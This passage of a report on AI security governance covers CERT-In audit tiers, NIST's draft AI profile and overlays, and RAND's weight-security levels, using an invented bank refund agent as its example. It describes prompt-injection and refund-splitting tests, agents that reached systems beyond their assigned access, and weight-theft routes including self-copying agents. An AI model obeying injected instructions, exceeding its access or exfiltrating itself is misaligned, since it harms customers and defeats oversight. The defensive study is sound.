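| High | An empanelled auditor | Yearly, or every six months where the risk warrants it | A fuller risk and impact assessment, and security testing |
| Critical | An empanelled auditor | As for high | Continuous monitoring and a red-team exercise every year |

A red-team exercise is a simulated attack by people the organisation has hired or assigned for the purpose. To test the dispute agent, they might submit complaints containing hidden instructions or try to persuade it to pay the same claim twice. At a high rating, the bank would need security testing but not necessarily this yearly exercise.

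Small firms don't get lighter requirements at the high and critical tiers. A five-person start-up whose agent moves customers' money faces the same requirements as a bank, because the rating is based on harm to customers, who lose as much money either way. But the audit will take a far larger share of the start-up's budget.

Press accounts differ on what the lightest review must cover. Aryan reported that organisations should audit all nine of the guidelines' subject areas, or domains, whatever the tier. According to The Quint, audits of low-risk systems need to cover only governance and security, and all nine domains apply from moderate risk upwards. The Quint's account is more specific and fits better with a tier that requires only a basic internal review. On either account, an audit of the dispute agent should cover all nine domains.

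### The nine domains

The first domain is governance and accountability. Each of the nine domains needs a named owner, and one executive must answer to the board for all of them. At the bank, this should prevent the payments and technology teams from each assuming that the other is watching the agent.

The second covers data throughout its life, including quality and privacy. An auditor could check whether the agent sends the developer only the records needed for a dispute or the customer's whole payment history. The third covers model risk management, including how the bank decided that the model was good enough for the job and how it would assess a replacement.

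Ordinary security auditors rarely deal with the next two domains. The first is ethics, bias and fairness, where the auditor might test whether the agent rejects complaints written in Tamil more often than equally good complaints in English. The second is explainability and transparency. A customer whose claim the agent refused will want to know why, but a large language model's explanation of its own decision isn't reliable evidence of how it reached it. In his article in The Quint, Subimal Bhattacharjee suggests accepting tests of behaviour and logs of decisions for routine uses, and setting a far higher standard where AI affects a loan, a job or a welfare benefit. A refund is closer to a routine use, though 10,000 rupees is a lot of money to many customers.

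Security and resilience against attacks is the most familiar domain. Continuous monitoring and model drift covers changes after launch, which can happen even if no one alters the agent, for instance when fraudsters start telling different stories. Bhattacharjee argues that audits should test detection first, because none of the Indian organisations that AI agents entered in the incidents disclosed in October had noticed them.

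A requirement for human oversight is easy to satisfy on paper. An employee who approves 400 large refunds a day and rejects none may not be checking them. An auditor could test this by adding a few obviously bad refund claims to the queue and seeing whether anyone rejects them.

The last domain, third-party and supply-chain assurance, covers the bank's reliance on an American developer. The developer's assurance report can count as evidence, but The Legal 500 warns that the bank must still understand the risks of its own deployment. For example, a report on the developer's data centres won't show that the bank gave the agent the wrong account.

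The guidelines also call for training data, model configurations, prompts and later changes to remain traceable and independently verifiable throughout the system's life, The Indian Express reported. Read literally, this requirement would fail every company that deploys a closed model, because the company can't trace the training data or have anyone verify it. Auditors could report this gap under the audit guidelines of July 2025. If a company doesn't provide something within the audit's scope, the auditor must record that and the reason in the report and notify CERT-In, according to Aryan. Applied to hosted models, this rule would give CERT-In a record of what developers refuse to show their customers, which it could use if it ever decided to demand the information itself.

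### Extra checks for agents

Agents face additional checks, including for prompt injection and tool misuse. The Legal 500 lists issues that may come up: whether the agent could accidentally disclose data, what each tool lets it do, which actions need approval, whether logs record its steps, and whether someone can intervene.

An auditor can test most of these without seeing inside the model. To check the bank's refund limit, the auditor could submit a genuine claim for 15,000 rupees and see whether the agent waits for a human, then submit it again with a plea to be paid in two parts. If the agent splits the payment, the auditor has found a serious fault. The limit should apply to the total paid on a dispute, and the payment system should enforce it.

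A few requirements fit this dispute agent badly because it produces only text and payment requests. Hindustan Times reports that any organisation using generative AI must have a written ban on deepfakes of people who haven't agreed to them, and must attach labels of origin to AI-generated media. The bank will probably write the deepfake policy anyway because an auditor may ask for it, but the policy won't make refunds any safer.

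### When the audit goes badly

The audit must state the system's intended use, boundaries, architecture and risk rating, along with the security requirements for its vendors. If the auditors find two or more critical problems, or give an unsatisfactory opinion overall, the organisation needs a fresh audit within three months. A single critical problem doesn't trigger this by itself, so the bank has a reason to argue that two faults are the same one. For example, if the agent splits refunds and also obeys hidden instructions, the bank might say that both come from a badly enforced payment limit.

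The auditor can resist this kind of pressure more easily because the fee can't depend on the result. The 2025 guidelines also discourage testing that relies only on automated tools, according to Mondaq. That advice matters more for a model than for ordinary software, since a scanner that looks for known flaws in code won't test what happens when someone asks an agent to pay in two parts. According to Mondaq's *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*, the 2025 guidelines recommend contracts of two to three years with the same auditing firm for critical applications and those with many users. A longer contract gives auditors time to learn how an unfamiliar system behaves, but it also makes the client more valuable to them.

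An audit can quickly go out of date when the model keeps changing. The 2025 guidelines call for an audit before any major change, such as a technology migration or an adjustment that affects sensitive data. Aryan's report on them has no example involving a new version of an AI model. If a new version counts as a major change, the bank could need several audits a year, because frontier developers release models more than once a year. Otherwise, the bank may hold a clean audit of a model it no longer uses. The bank's best option is a contract that guarantees a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal, and then to rerun the auditor's tests before switching.

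### Systems that no auditor sees

The weakest point in the method is that the owner gives the first rating and can avoid the cost of an outside audit by rating the system low. CERT-In requires auditors to validate the rating, and the auditor's rating prevails if it is higher. But The Quint points out that an outside auditor may never review a system that its owner rates low.

The gap is narrower for a bank, because its regulator already requires a general cybersecurity audit by an empanelled firm. Under the 2025 guidelines, that audit should work from a complete and current list of the organisation's assets. An auditor who sees an "AI complaints assistant" rated low on that list can ask what it does and learn that it pays refunds. This check fails if the bank left the agent off the list or if the auditor accepts the label without asking. Companies outside regulated sectors may not have even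 this check.

Bhattacharjee proposes that CERT-In publish sample low ratings, carry out random checks and release anonymised compliance figures each year. Random checks would do the most to change behaviour, because a company that deliberately underrates its systems will worry only if it might be checked. The published samples would help honest companies that are unsure of their ratings.

### Rating the use instead of the model

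None of the seven factors that The Legal 500 names measures how capable the underlying model is. If the bank used the same model to draft a staff newsletter, it could fairly rate that system low. This is usually sensible, because the newsletter can't lose anyone's money and the bank knows far more about its own use of the model than about the model's general abilities. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* cites experts who said the classification seemed to borrow from the European Union's approach. California's SB 53 instead covers models based on the computing power used to train them, regardless of how they are used.

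The drawback appears when the developer replaces the model with a much more capable one. Every score in the bank's table could stay the same, because the agent still reads the same records and issues the same refunds. But the new model may be able to get around restrictions that the old one could not. The October disclosures show that an agent can reach more than its assigned access suggests. In one case, The Indian Express reported, an agent doing research with information from an American company reached sensitive information at an IT services firm in Noida that had previously done back-office work for that company. Anyone rating the agent on its assigned task would have had no reason to count the Noida firm's systems as within its reach.

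The trigger for systems that people can't reliably stop covers part of this risk, since a more capable agent might be harder to interrupt, but an agent can also do damage before anyone decides to stop it. A bank could go further than the guidelines and score each new model on what it could do with the credentials and network connections available to it, instead of on what its instructions tell it to do. That would often give a higher rating, and it would give the bank a reason to remove connections the agent doesn't need.

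### Whether there are enough auditors

Even if the ratings were perfect, the audits would still need firms able to do them. CERT-In had empanelled 200 firms by July 2025, according to Aryan, and the government counted 237 in March 2026, though another official note from 2026 gives 231. CERT-In has not said how many of them can audit AI. It began empanelling firms long before it issued the AI guidelines, and a firm could qualify by being good at testing websites and networks. Auditing the nine domains also takes people who can test a model for unfair treatment, which relies more on statistics than on hacking skills.

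Ordinary audits show some sign of strain. In a circular, the National Stock Exchange of India advises its trading members to check how many other members an auditing firm is serving and how large its audit team is, so that the team has enough time to do the work properly. AI audits will add to the load. If all 237 firms were competent and each completed 20 AI audits a year, they would cover fewer than 5,000 systems nationwide, and one large bank may run dozens of systems.

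The government is trying to train more people. *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament in July 2026 about a certification programme in AI security called CSPAI. The auditing firms also hold an annual conference. Its theme in April 2026 was "future-ready audits", and more than 500 people attended, according to the Government of Goa's *CERT-In Samvaad 2026 Convenes in Goa* (2026). A certificate shows that a person has passed a course, but it would be more useful to know how many firms have found a serious fault in an AI agent. CERT-In could find out by giving applicants a deliberately flawed agent to examine.

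Until the supply of suitable auditors improves, a bank choosing one has to do some of CERT-In's vetting itself. The 2025 guidelines already require clients to check the credentials of everyone on the audit team against CERT-In's public records. The bank could also request an anonymised report from an earlier audit of an AI agent and ask who on the team will write the injected complaints.

Sharing audits would help the supply of auditors go further. The Quint proposes letting small firms rely on an audit of the vendor, so that a thousand users of one chatbot need not each pay for a review of the same model. A shared audit could also fill several blanks in the bank's AIBOM, because the auditor could examine the training data and the machines that run the model in confidence and report the results to every customer. The guidelines can't compel the developer to admit an Indian auditor, but it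 might prefer one thorough inspection to hundreds of questionnaires. Each customer would still need someone to check its own tools, accounts and payment limits, which an audit of the developer would not cover.

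## Setting priorities and choosing controls with NIST's profile and overlays

An auditor can tell the bank that its dispute agent needs better safeguards, but the bank still has to decide which problem to fix first and what would count as fixing it. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework can help with the first decision, and NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, can help with the second. The AI profile for the framework and the AI overlays for the catalogue are still drafts as of December 2026.

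### How the framework works

The Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014, and NIST published version 2.0 in February 2024. Version 2.0 has six functions, divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory is one outcome, written as a single sentence. For example, the first outcome in the "protect" function's identity and access category (PR.AA-01) is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware.

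The framework lets each organisation choose its method. A five-person company might achieve PR.AA-01 with a password manager, while a bank might need a team and several specialised products.

To apply the framework, an organisation lists the outcomes it achieves now (its current profile) and those it wants to achieve (its target profile). It then turns the gaps between the two into a work plan. NIST also helps write community profiles, which complete part of this work for all organisations in an industry or all users of a certain technology. The AI profile is one of these, so the bank would start from it when writing its own target profile.

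### The draft profile for AI

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI changes about each of the framework's 106 subcategories. NIST released it on 16 December 2025 as a preliminary draft, which comes before its usual first public draft. The authors assume that readers already run a cybersecurity programme. They deliberately leave "AI" undefined, so the profile covers search engines as well as frontier models.

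Every subcategory has separate entries for three "focus areas". Secure covers protecting AI systems, including their data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI for cybersecurity work, such as sorting alerts. Thwart covers preparing for attackers who use AI. The bank needs Secure for its dispute agent and Thwart for fraudsters who forge receipts with AI. It needs Defend only if it uses AI to protect itself.

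Each entry also has a proposed priority from 1 to 3. Organisations should normally address priority 1 entries as soon as their resources allow, then priority 2 entries. Megas and colleagues call priority 3 entries "foundational", meaning generally important and less urgent, but not low priority. They call the ranking subjective and expect organisations to adjust it.

The table gives the priorities for four subcategories and summarises the advice for securing an AI system. The entry for PR.AA-01 also appears in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from April.

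| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart | Advice for securing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05: the organisation understands what it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 | Identify the business results that rely on AI, and teach users to spot its mistakes and respond to them |
| GV.RR-02: people know and carry out their security roles | 3 | 1 | 2 | Decide who is accountable for what an autonomous system does |
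| GV.PO-02: security policy keeps up with changes | 1 | 1 | 2 | Update policies more often, because threats and AI abilities change quickly |
| PR.AA-01: the organisation manages identities and credentials | 1 | 2 | 1 | Give AI systems their own identities, so that staff can trace each action to a system |

The ranking of GV.RR-02, which covers deciding who answers for an autonomous system, is hard to justify for the bank. It gets a 1 if the system defends a network but only a 3 if the system does anything else. An agent that pays refunds can do as much damage as one that blocks suspicious traffic, so the bank should move this outcome to the top of its list.

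PR.AA-01 has the highest priority, 1, under Thwart, but the advice there is only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The reason given is that AI makes it easier for attackers to get credentials, so an old defence has become more urgent. That is sensible, but a reader who sees only the 1 can't tell whether the urgent work is new.

### Profiles for the bank and the developer

Many commenters thought the draft had too little on agents. In response, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session on 5 May listed possible additions, including transaction limits, extra approval for sensitive actions, short-lived credentials and logs that connect each action to a request. The bank's target profile below is based partly on that list. The details of both companies are invented.

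| Outcome | Bank's priority | Bank's current profile | Bank's target profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05 | 1 | Staff know that the agent needs the developer's API, but have no plan for an outage | Staff can handle disputes by hand for three days, and practise this twice a year |
| GV.RR-02 | 1 (raised from 3) | The payments and technology teams each think that the other is responsible | One executive answers for every refund, and the duty manager can suspend the agent |
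| GV.PO-02 | 1 | The bank reviews its rules once a year, and the refund limit applies to each payment | The bank reviews its rules at every change of model or tools, and the payment system enforces a limit on the total for each dispute |
| PR.AA-01 | 1 | The agent's account can only issue refunds, but its key never expires and a reporting tool also uses it | Only the agent uses the account, its credentials expire within an hour, and logs link each refund to a complaint and any approval |

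The developer could start from the same four outcomes.

| Outcome | Developer's priority | Developer's current profile | Developer's target profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05 | 1 | The company lists its cloud and chip suppliers, but not the AI agents that write much of its code | The list includes those agents and what each can reach |
| GV.RR-02 | 1 (raised from 3) | Nobody in particular answers for agents that researchers run internally | Every internal agent has a named owner who can stop it |
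| GV.PO-02 | 1 | The company reviews its security policy before each public release | It also does so before staff start using a new model internally |
| PR.AA-01 | 1 | Some researchers have permanent access to all the model weights | Training, serving and monitoring systems have separate identities, and people get access to weights only for a set task and time |

The two companies have the same priorities but little work in common. The bank can finish most of its list within a few months by changing accounts, limits and job descriptions. Removing researchers' permanent access to the weights would change how the developer does research day to day, and its staff may well resist.

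The profile suits the bank better than the developer. Megas and colleagues include AI developers in their intended audience, but they describe Secure as managing the challenges of "integrating AI" into an organisation. Their examples are restaurants forecasting demand, insurers setting premiums and power grids balancing loads. The developer is a supplier, so it should add GV.OC-04, a neighbouring outcome that covers the services outsiders depend on. It also has priority 1 under Secure, with advice to tell users about the AI's intended use and known limitations.

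Commenters noticed this problem too and asked NIST to separate the duties of developers, deployers and users, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the 12 May session. NIST prefers a list of typical roles, which an organisation could use to assign every outcome to somebody. This works well inside one company, but it doesn't settle what the bank can expect from the developer, because a bank can't assign jobs to another company's staff. NIST seems aware of the gap, since it also asked participants how to spread accountability across the supply chain.

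The same essay discusses AI bills of materials, which would help the bank more directly. Some commenters wanted NIST to leave them out of the profile because the standards and tools are immature. NIST leaned towards keeping them and publishing a minimum set of fields. Its 14 candidate fields include the system's standing instructions and evidence of which weights are running, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. With that evidence, the bank could check whether the model behind a version label had changed. However, NIST worried that writing the list might distract from the profile's purpose.

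### Whether to keep the priorities

The next draft may have no priorities. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft, and many readers found the priority ranking unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the first working session, on 28 April, set out four options: define the three levels better, add a fourth level for work that must come first, replace the ranking with a measure of how much AI changes each outcome, or drop the ranking entirely, which NIST preferred.

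NIST's main argument is that no single ranking suits everyone. A hospital and a shop face different dangers, and a company that follows a second community profile might find that the two rankings conflict. AI also changes quickly enough to make a ranking out of date. NIST also worried that when security teams use the profile to ask for money, a manager could point to a priority rating of 3 and refuse. Its existing profiles for hybrid satellite networks and for positioning and timing services don't assign priorities either.

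But security chiefs had told NIST that they needed a ranking. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), the slides from a January workshop, reported that they were already busy with daily operations and "could benefit from prioritization". Without a ranking, they face 106 outcomes in each of three focus areas, or 318 entries. A ranking of 1 from NIST can also help a team get funding.

The bank's experience with GV.RR-02 supports both sides. The ranking was wrong for its agent, but it prompted the bank to think about why. NIST could keep much of the benefit by ranking outcomes for a few specific uses, such as a customer-service agent that can spend money. People at the workshop had already asked for use cases.

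The option of showing how much AI changes each outcome also deserved more attention, because a team with a mature security programme mostly needs to know what new work AI adds. NIST's mock-up of this option was confusing, though. It marked PR.AA-01 as "minimal" under Secure, where the draft gives AI-specific advice, and as "substantial" under Thwart, where standard practices apply. The labels may have been placeholders.

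NIST also wants to replace the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which commenters found ambiguous, with a statement that it identified no considerations specific to AI. The new wording is more honest, because NIST may have missed some. But NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still describes existing security activities as sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk. NIST passed over a more careful version that included a reminder for organisations to apply their safeguards to an AI system's components, outputs and actions.

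### From outcomes to controls

The profile's references point to the control catalogue. Under PR.AA-01, for example, NIST lists 14 controls from SP 800-53, including one on managing accounts and one on how services prove their identity to each other. The bank's engineers can look up each control and decide how to apply it to the agent's account.

SP 800-53 contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families, such as access control and incident response. Each control has a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. An enhancement makes a control stronger or more specific.

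No system needs the whole catalogue. A federal agency first rates the harm that would result from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, rating each as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline, a predefined selection of controls. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 controls and enhancements. The agency then tailors the baseline by removing controls that don't apply, setting the values that controls leave open and adding any other controls the system needs.

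A private company can follow the same steps voluntarily. The bank would probably rate its agent moderate, because wrong refunds could cause serious losses but wouldn't threaten the bank's survival. This is consistent with the high rating under CERT-In's guidelines, because the two scales measure different things. Anyone who uses both should write down which one a rating comes from.

An overlay is a set of controls already tailored to a whole class of systems. NIST has earlier overlays for email and industrial control systems. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but it could be dangerous if it shuts out the operator of a chemical plant during an emergency. Specialists can solve such a problem once, in an overlay that every plant can use.

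Someone who looks up the control references for only one outcome can miss other controls they need. The controls listed for PR.AA-01 don't include least privilege, which belongs to another outcome in the same category. A bank that stopped after PR.AA-01 could give the agent its own traceable account and never check how much that account can do.

### The AI overlays

NIST proposed its AI overlays, now called COSIS, in August 2025. The bank's agent best fits the single-agent use case, one of five planned. The overlay for generative assistants should also be relevant, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays. The American company would use the overlay for developers.

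So far NIST has published details only for predictive AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes this as using past data to forecast outcomes, such as when a lender assesses a credit application. NIST (2026) released an outline of the predictive AI overlay for the January workshop. It covers two examples, a system that predicts equipment failure and one that screens job applicants. NIST starts with known attacks from its catalogue of attacks on AI, matches them to controls, checks which of those controls the moderate baseline already includes, and then tailors the controls.

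The outline covers 11 controls in detail. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay would add the other six. NIST writes new explanatory discussion for all 11, but it fills in a blank in the control's text for only one and changes none of their requirements. It lists 48 more controls and enhancements that might be included, such as voltage regulation for power equipment.

One of those 48 is an enhancement that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This works for sensors on a factory machine, but not for NIST's own hiring example, where strangers send in their CVs, or for the bank, whose agent has to read complaints from the public. An overlay for agents will need another way to handle untrusted text.

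The outline's version of least privilege is more useful. In it, NIST applies the principle to AI agents as well as people, and suggests separate identities for the systems that train, run and monitor a model. The developer can use this advice now, even though its own overlay doesn't exist.

### One control before and after tailoring

The control with the newly filled blank is RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning. The last row shows how the bank might adapt it for the dispute agent.

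| Version | When to scan |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | At a frequency the organisation chooses, and when new vulnerabilities that could affect the system come to light |
| Outline for predictive AI | The frequency becomes: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on a risk assessment |
| The bank's version | Before launch, before switching to a new model version, after any change to the agent's tools or instructions, and every two weeks |

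The tailoring in the outline fixes a weakness by tying scanning to changes in the model as well as to the calendar. Under the original wording, a company could scan on the first of each month, replace its model on the second and run the new one unscanned for four weeks.

The organisation still has to set the interval and decide which changes are significant, and the bank can scan in time only if the developer gives advance notice of a new model. The bank would also need penetration testing, a separate control among NIST's 48 candidates, to find out whether a cleverly worded complaint can trick the agent.

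### Guidance for developers

Until their overlay is ready, developers can use two other NIST documents. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adapts NIST's advice on secure software development to generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. It identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security, such as the training data and weights, and recommends ways to protect them. For example, it advises developers to check training data for signs of tampering before using it. Ordinary software development has no equivalent step because ordinary programs aren't trained on data.

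AI 800-1 covers how a developer can anticipate, measure and reduce the harm that people could do by misusing its model. One of its objectives is to manage the risk of model theft. According to the workshop slides, NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. NIST still listed it as a draft in October 2026.

A developer needs both, because it could protect its training data and weights perfectly and still sell a model that helps criminals write malicious software. NIST has suggested that it could map the catalogue's controls to the practices in the two documents if it has the resources. That would save developers work, since a company that sells to the government already has to report on SP 800-53 controls. Until then, each developer has to do its own mapping, and customers will find it hard to compare the results across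 developers.

### How far the work has got

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST planned to publish drafts of the general method and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. At the beginning of December 2026, the project's page still had only the January outline, and NIST had published no overlay for generative AI, agents or developers.

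The profile has also moved slowly. In mid-November, nearly a year after the preliminary draft, NIST still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The roadmap shows at least one more draft and a third workshop before the final version. NIST plans to release that version as a spreadsheet as well as a PDF, so users can sort and filter the entries.

The delay matters most for agents, which are already in wide use. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from May, reported more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security, which will feed into the agent overlay. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common requests included an overlay or profile specifically for agents and "deterministic" enforcement, meaning rules that ordinary code applies the same way every time. The bank's limit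 on total refunds is one example, provided the payment system enforces it. The bank can't wait until 2027 to set that limit.

### The case for building on existing standards

NIST chose not to write a separate security standard for AI, partly because security professionals had told it to "not reinvent the wheel". In the April slides, it argued that the controls for AI will "largely be similar" to those for any software. Many organisations already use SP 800-53 and have staff who know how to assess it. A new standard would give those staff a second set of paperwork, often for the same server.

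The intrusions that CERT-In disclosed in October support NIST's argument. The company that kept its passwords in plain text needed to follow decades-old advice much more than it needed new advice on AI.

NIST's own example is less convincing. In the essay for the April session, it argued that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. That is true of a copy on a disk, but to answer customers the developer normally has to decrypt the weights in the memory of many machines at once, where disk encryption doesn't protect them. A commenter whose view is summarised in the essay objected more broadly that theft of weights, attacks through prompts and risks in training data go beyond standard controls.

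Existing controls work least well when a safeguard depends on how the model behaves. NIST's candidate controls for the predictive overlay include an enhancement that requires a system to respond to invalid input in a predictable, documented way. A payment form can do this by rejecting letters in the amount field, but no developer can document how a large language model will respond to every misleading complaint. An auditor could fail every such model or accept a vague description, and neither would make customers safer. The bank would do better to apply the requirement to the payment system, which can reject a bad request from the agent every time.

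NIST reported that participants at the January workshop asked for more examples of agents, illustrative use cases and guidance on testing, but also warned that overly specific content would soon be out of date. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) also lists the profile's stability over time as a main theme. Keeping the profile general and putting the detail in overlays is a reasonable way to meet both needs, but for now users have only the general profile.

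### How strong a safeguard has to be

Neither the profile's priorities nor its outcomes specify how strong a safeguard must be. Suppose two developers both give top priority to managing credentials. One requires a password and a code from a phone. The other requires a physical security key, a second person's approval and a locked-down computer. Both can report that they achieve PR.AA-01, though a capable spy agency would find the first far easier to defeat. RAND's security levels for model weights do specify strength, based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to withstand.

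The overlays may come closer, because controls are more specific than outcomes, but NIST's outline assumes that an AI system has a moderate rating, which is too low for a frontier developer. Under NIST's definitions, a system rates high if its failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and the theft of a frontier model's weights could plausibly do that. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption. Until it does, a frontier developer should start from the high baseline.

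For agents, strength also includes how often they get things right. In a response to NIST's request for information, Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, according to the Technology Policy Institute. If the bank's agent handled 10,000 disputes a day, 99.9% reliability would mean ten mistakes a day, and 99.999% would mean one every ten days. The bank could tolerate ten mistakes a day if each were small and reversible, but not if fraudsters had learned how to cause them, because they would do so as often as they could.

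A customer can learn very little from a supplier's claim to follow NIST's AI guidance, because NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. A company could adopt two controls and truthfully advertise that it uses the overlays. The bank should write the numbers of specific controls into its contract with the developer and fill in the blanks in those controls. An auditor can check a clause that requires the developer to scan its serving software every week and to give the bank 30 days' notice before changing the model, whereas a clause that says only "The developer follows RA-05" is hard to enforce.

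## Protecting model weights from theft and copying

A bank can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but a developer has no similar remedy if somebody copies its model weights. Even if the developer finds out how the thief got in and closes the gap, the thief still has a working model and can run it on rented chips, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, or pass it on. The developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to the copy, because they run on the developer's own servers.

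Stealing a frontier model is far cheaper than making one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words).

Companies often keep their most valuable encryption keys in special hardware that uses a key but never releases it. Nobody sells an equivalent for a frontier model. The servers that answer customers need the weights continuously, often in several data centres, and researchers need them to study and improve the model. The defender's main advantage is that the weights can fill a terabyte or more, so an engineer can't memorise them as they could the model's architecture.

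The best-known leaks didn't require a break-in. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In the invented case, the developer avoids this risk by hosting the model itself. If the bank ran its own copy, the developer would have to trust the bank's staff too.

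### The five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
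| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, testing by outsiders |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two-person approval |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights during use |
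| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, or "attack vectors", and asked the experts to estimate each kind of attacker's chance of succeeding with each method against a technology company with only basic protection. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80% chance, according to RAND's press release (2024). The researchers generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest level at which attackers had a realistic chance of succeeding with the method it was meant to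 block. They then adjusted the lists of safeguards with the experts' help.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed more widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop anybody, while others believed that no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. Most specialists would therefore agree on what a developer means by claiming SL2, but not SL4.

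### RAND's standard for SL3

RAND described its 2024 lists as informational, not as a standard. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND released on 25 August 2026, is much closer to one. It sets out 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer should be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

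The figure of 31 roughly fits the earlier analysis, in which eight of the 38 vectors were realistic only for state-level attackers. Criminals and insiders share a level because stopping them takes a similar investment, though the safeguards differ, such as firewalls against foreign ransomware gangs and background checks for engineers with access.

The number of controls is a poor measure of how strict the standard is. NIST's moderate baseline is longer, but it is meant to protect a whole information system of almost any kind, while RAND's selection is meant only to keep the weights from being stolen. A developer that already follows SP 800-53 can reuse evidence it has collected for other customers.

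SL3, as RAND described it in 2024, goes beyond NIST's high baseline by including versions of two-person approval, decoys, red-team exercises and measures to stop people from smuggling data out. SP 800-53 has controls for all four, but the high baseline selects none of them. One of RAND's decoys is a fake copy of the weights on a badly protected server. No employee has a reason to open the file, so the security team gets an alert if anyone does. Many of the experts doubted that decoys work.

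The biggest change from normal practice concerns the developer's own researchers. Under SL3 even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. RAND offered three ways for them to keep working:

- They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run any code they like on a server that releases only a small amount of data.
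- They can work freely on an isolated computer in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

Checking a function is hard because an engineer can copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one weight at a time. RAND also acknowledged that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work would fail all three tests because they need full access to the weights.

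RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make full copies. Some experts wanted access cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers at the invented company who have permanent access to all the weights would lose it under any of these proposals.

Data centres also need additions to the ordinary baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and recording where the networks that connect AI chips need different safeguards.

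The timetable deserves some scepticism. In 2024 RAND said its most urgent measures, such as keeping all copies in a few monitored places and reducing the number of people with access, were not widely in use but feasible within a year. A developer that started then would have had much of SL3 in place before the 2026 standard came out. Most of the delay is probably because the measures hinder research, and a list of controls can't change that.

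### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because model weights are so large, a developer can protect them by limiting how much data can leave its facilities. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them would take a thief about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but about 93 days at one megabit a second.

A thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model can still perform well with four, so a compressed copy would be a quarter of the size. Some models also have specialised parts, and part of such a model might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised assuming that a useful copy would be no more than a tenth of the file's size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also argues that compression makes theft more feasible, and recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most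 effective defences.

The last column of the table uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which allows a site to send out data equal to at most 5% of the size of the weights in a year. For this model, that is about 13 kilobits a second.

| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 5% of the weights a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
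| A compressed copy (250 gigabytes) | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 5 years |
| RAND's cautious assumption (100 gigabytes) | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 2 years |

A limit of one megabit a second would still let a thief take nearly four full copies of the model a year, so it helps only if somebody notices the theft within days. The 5% limit protects the model much better, because the model would probably be obsolete before the thief had finished copying it.

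Such a limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. The same limit would slow down an AI agent that tried to copy itself elsewhere. According to The National Law Review, the American agencies' practices of October 2026 name the copying of weights as a channel that operators should restrict.

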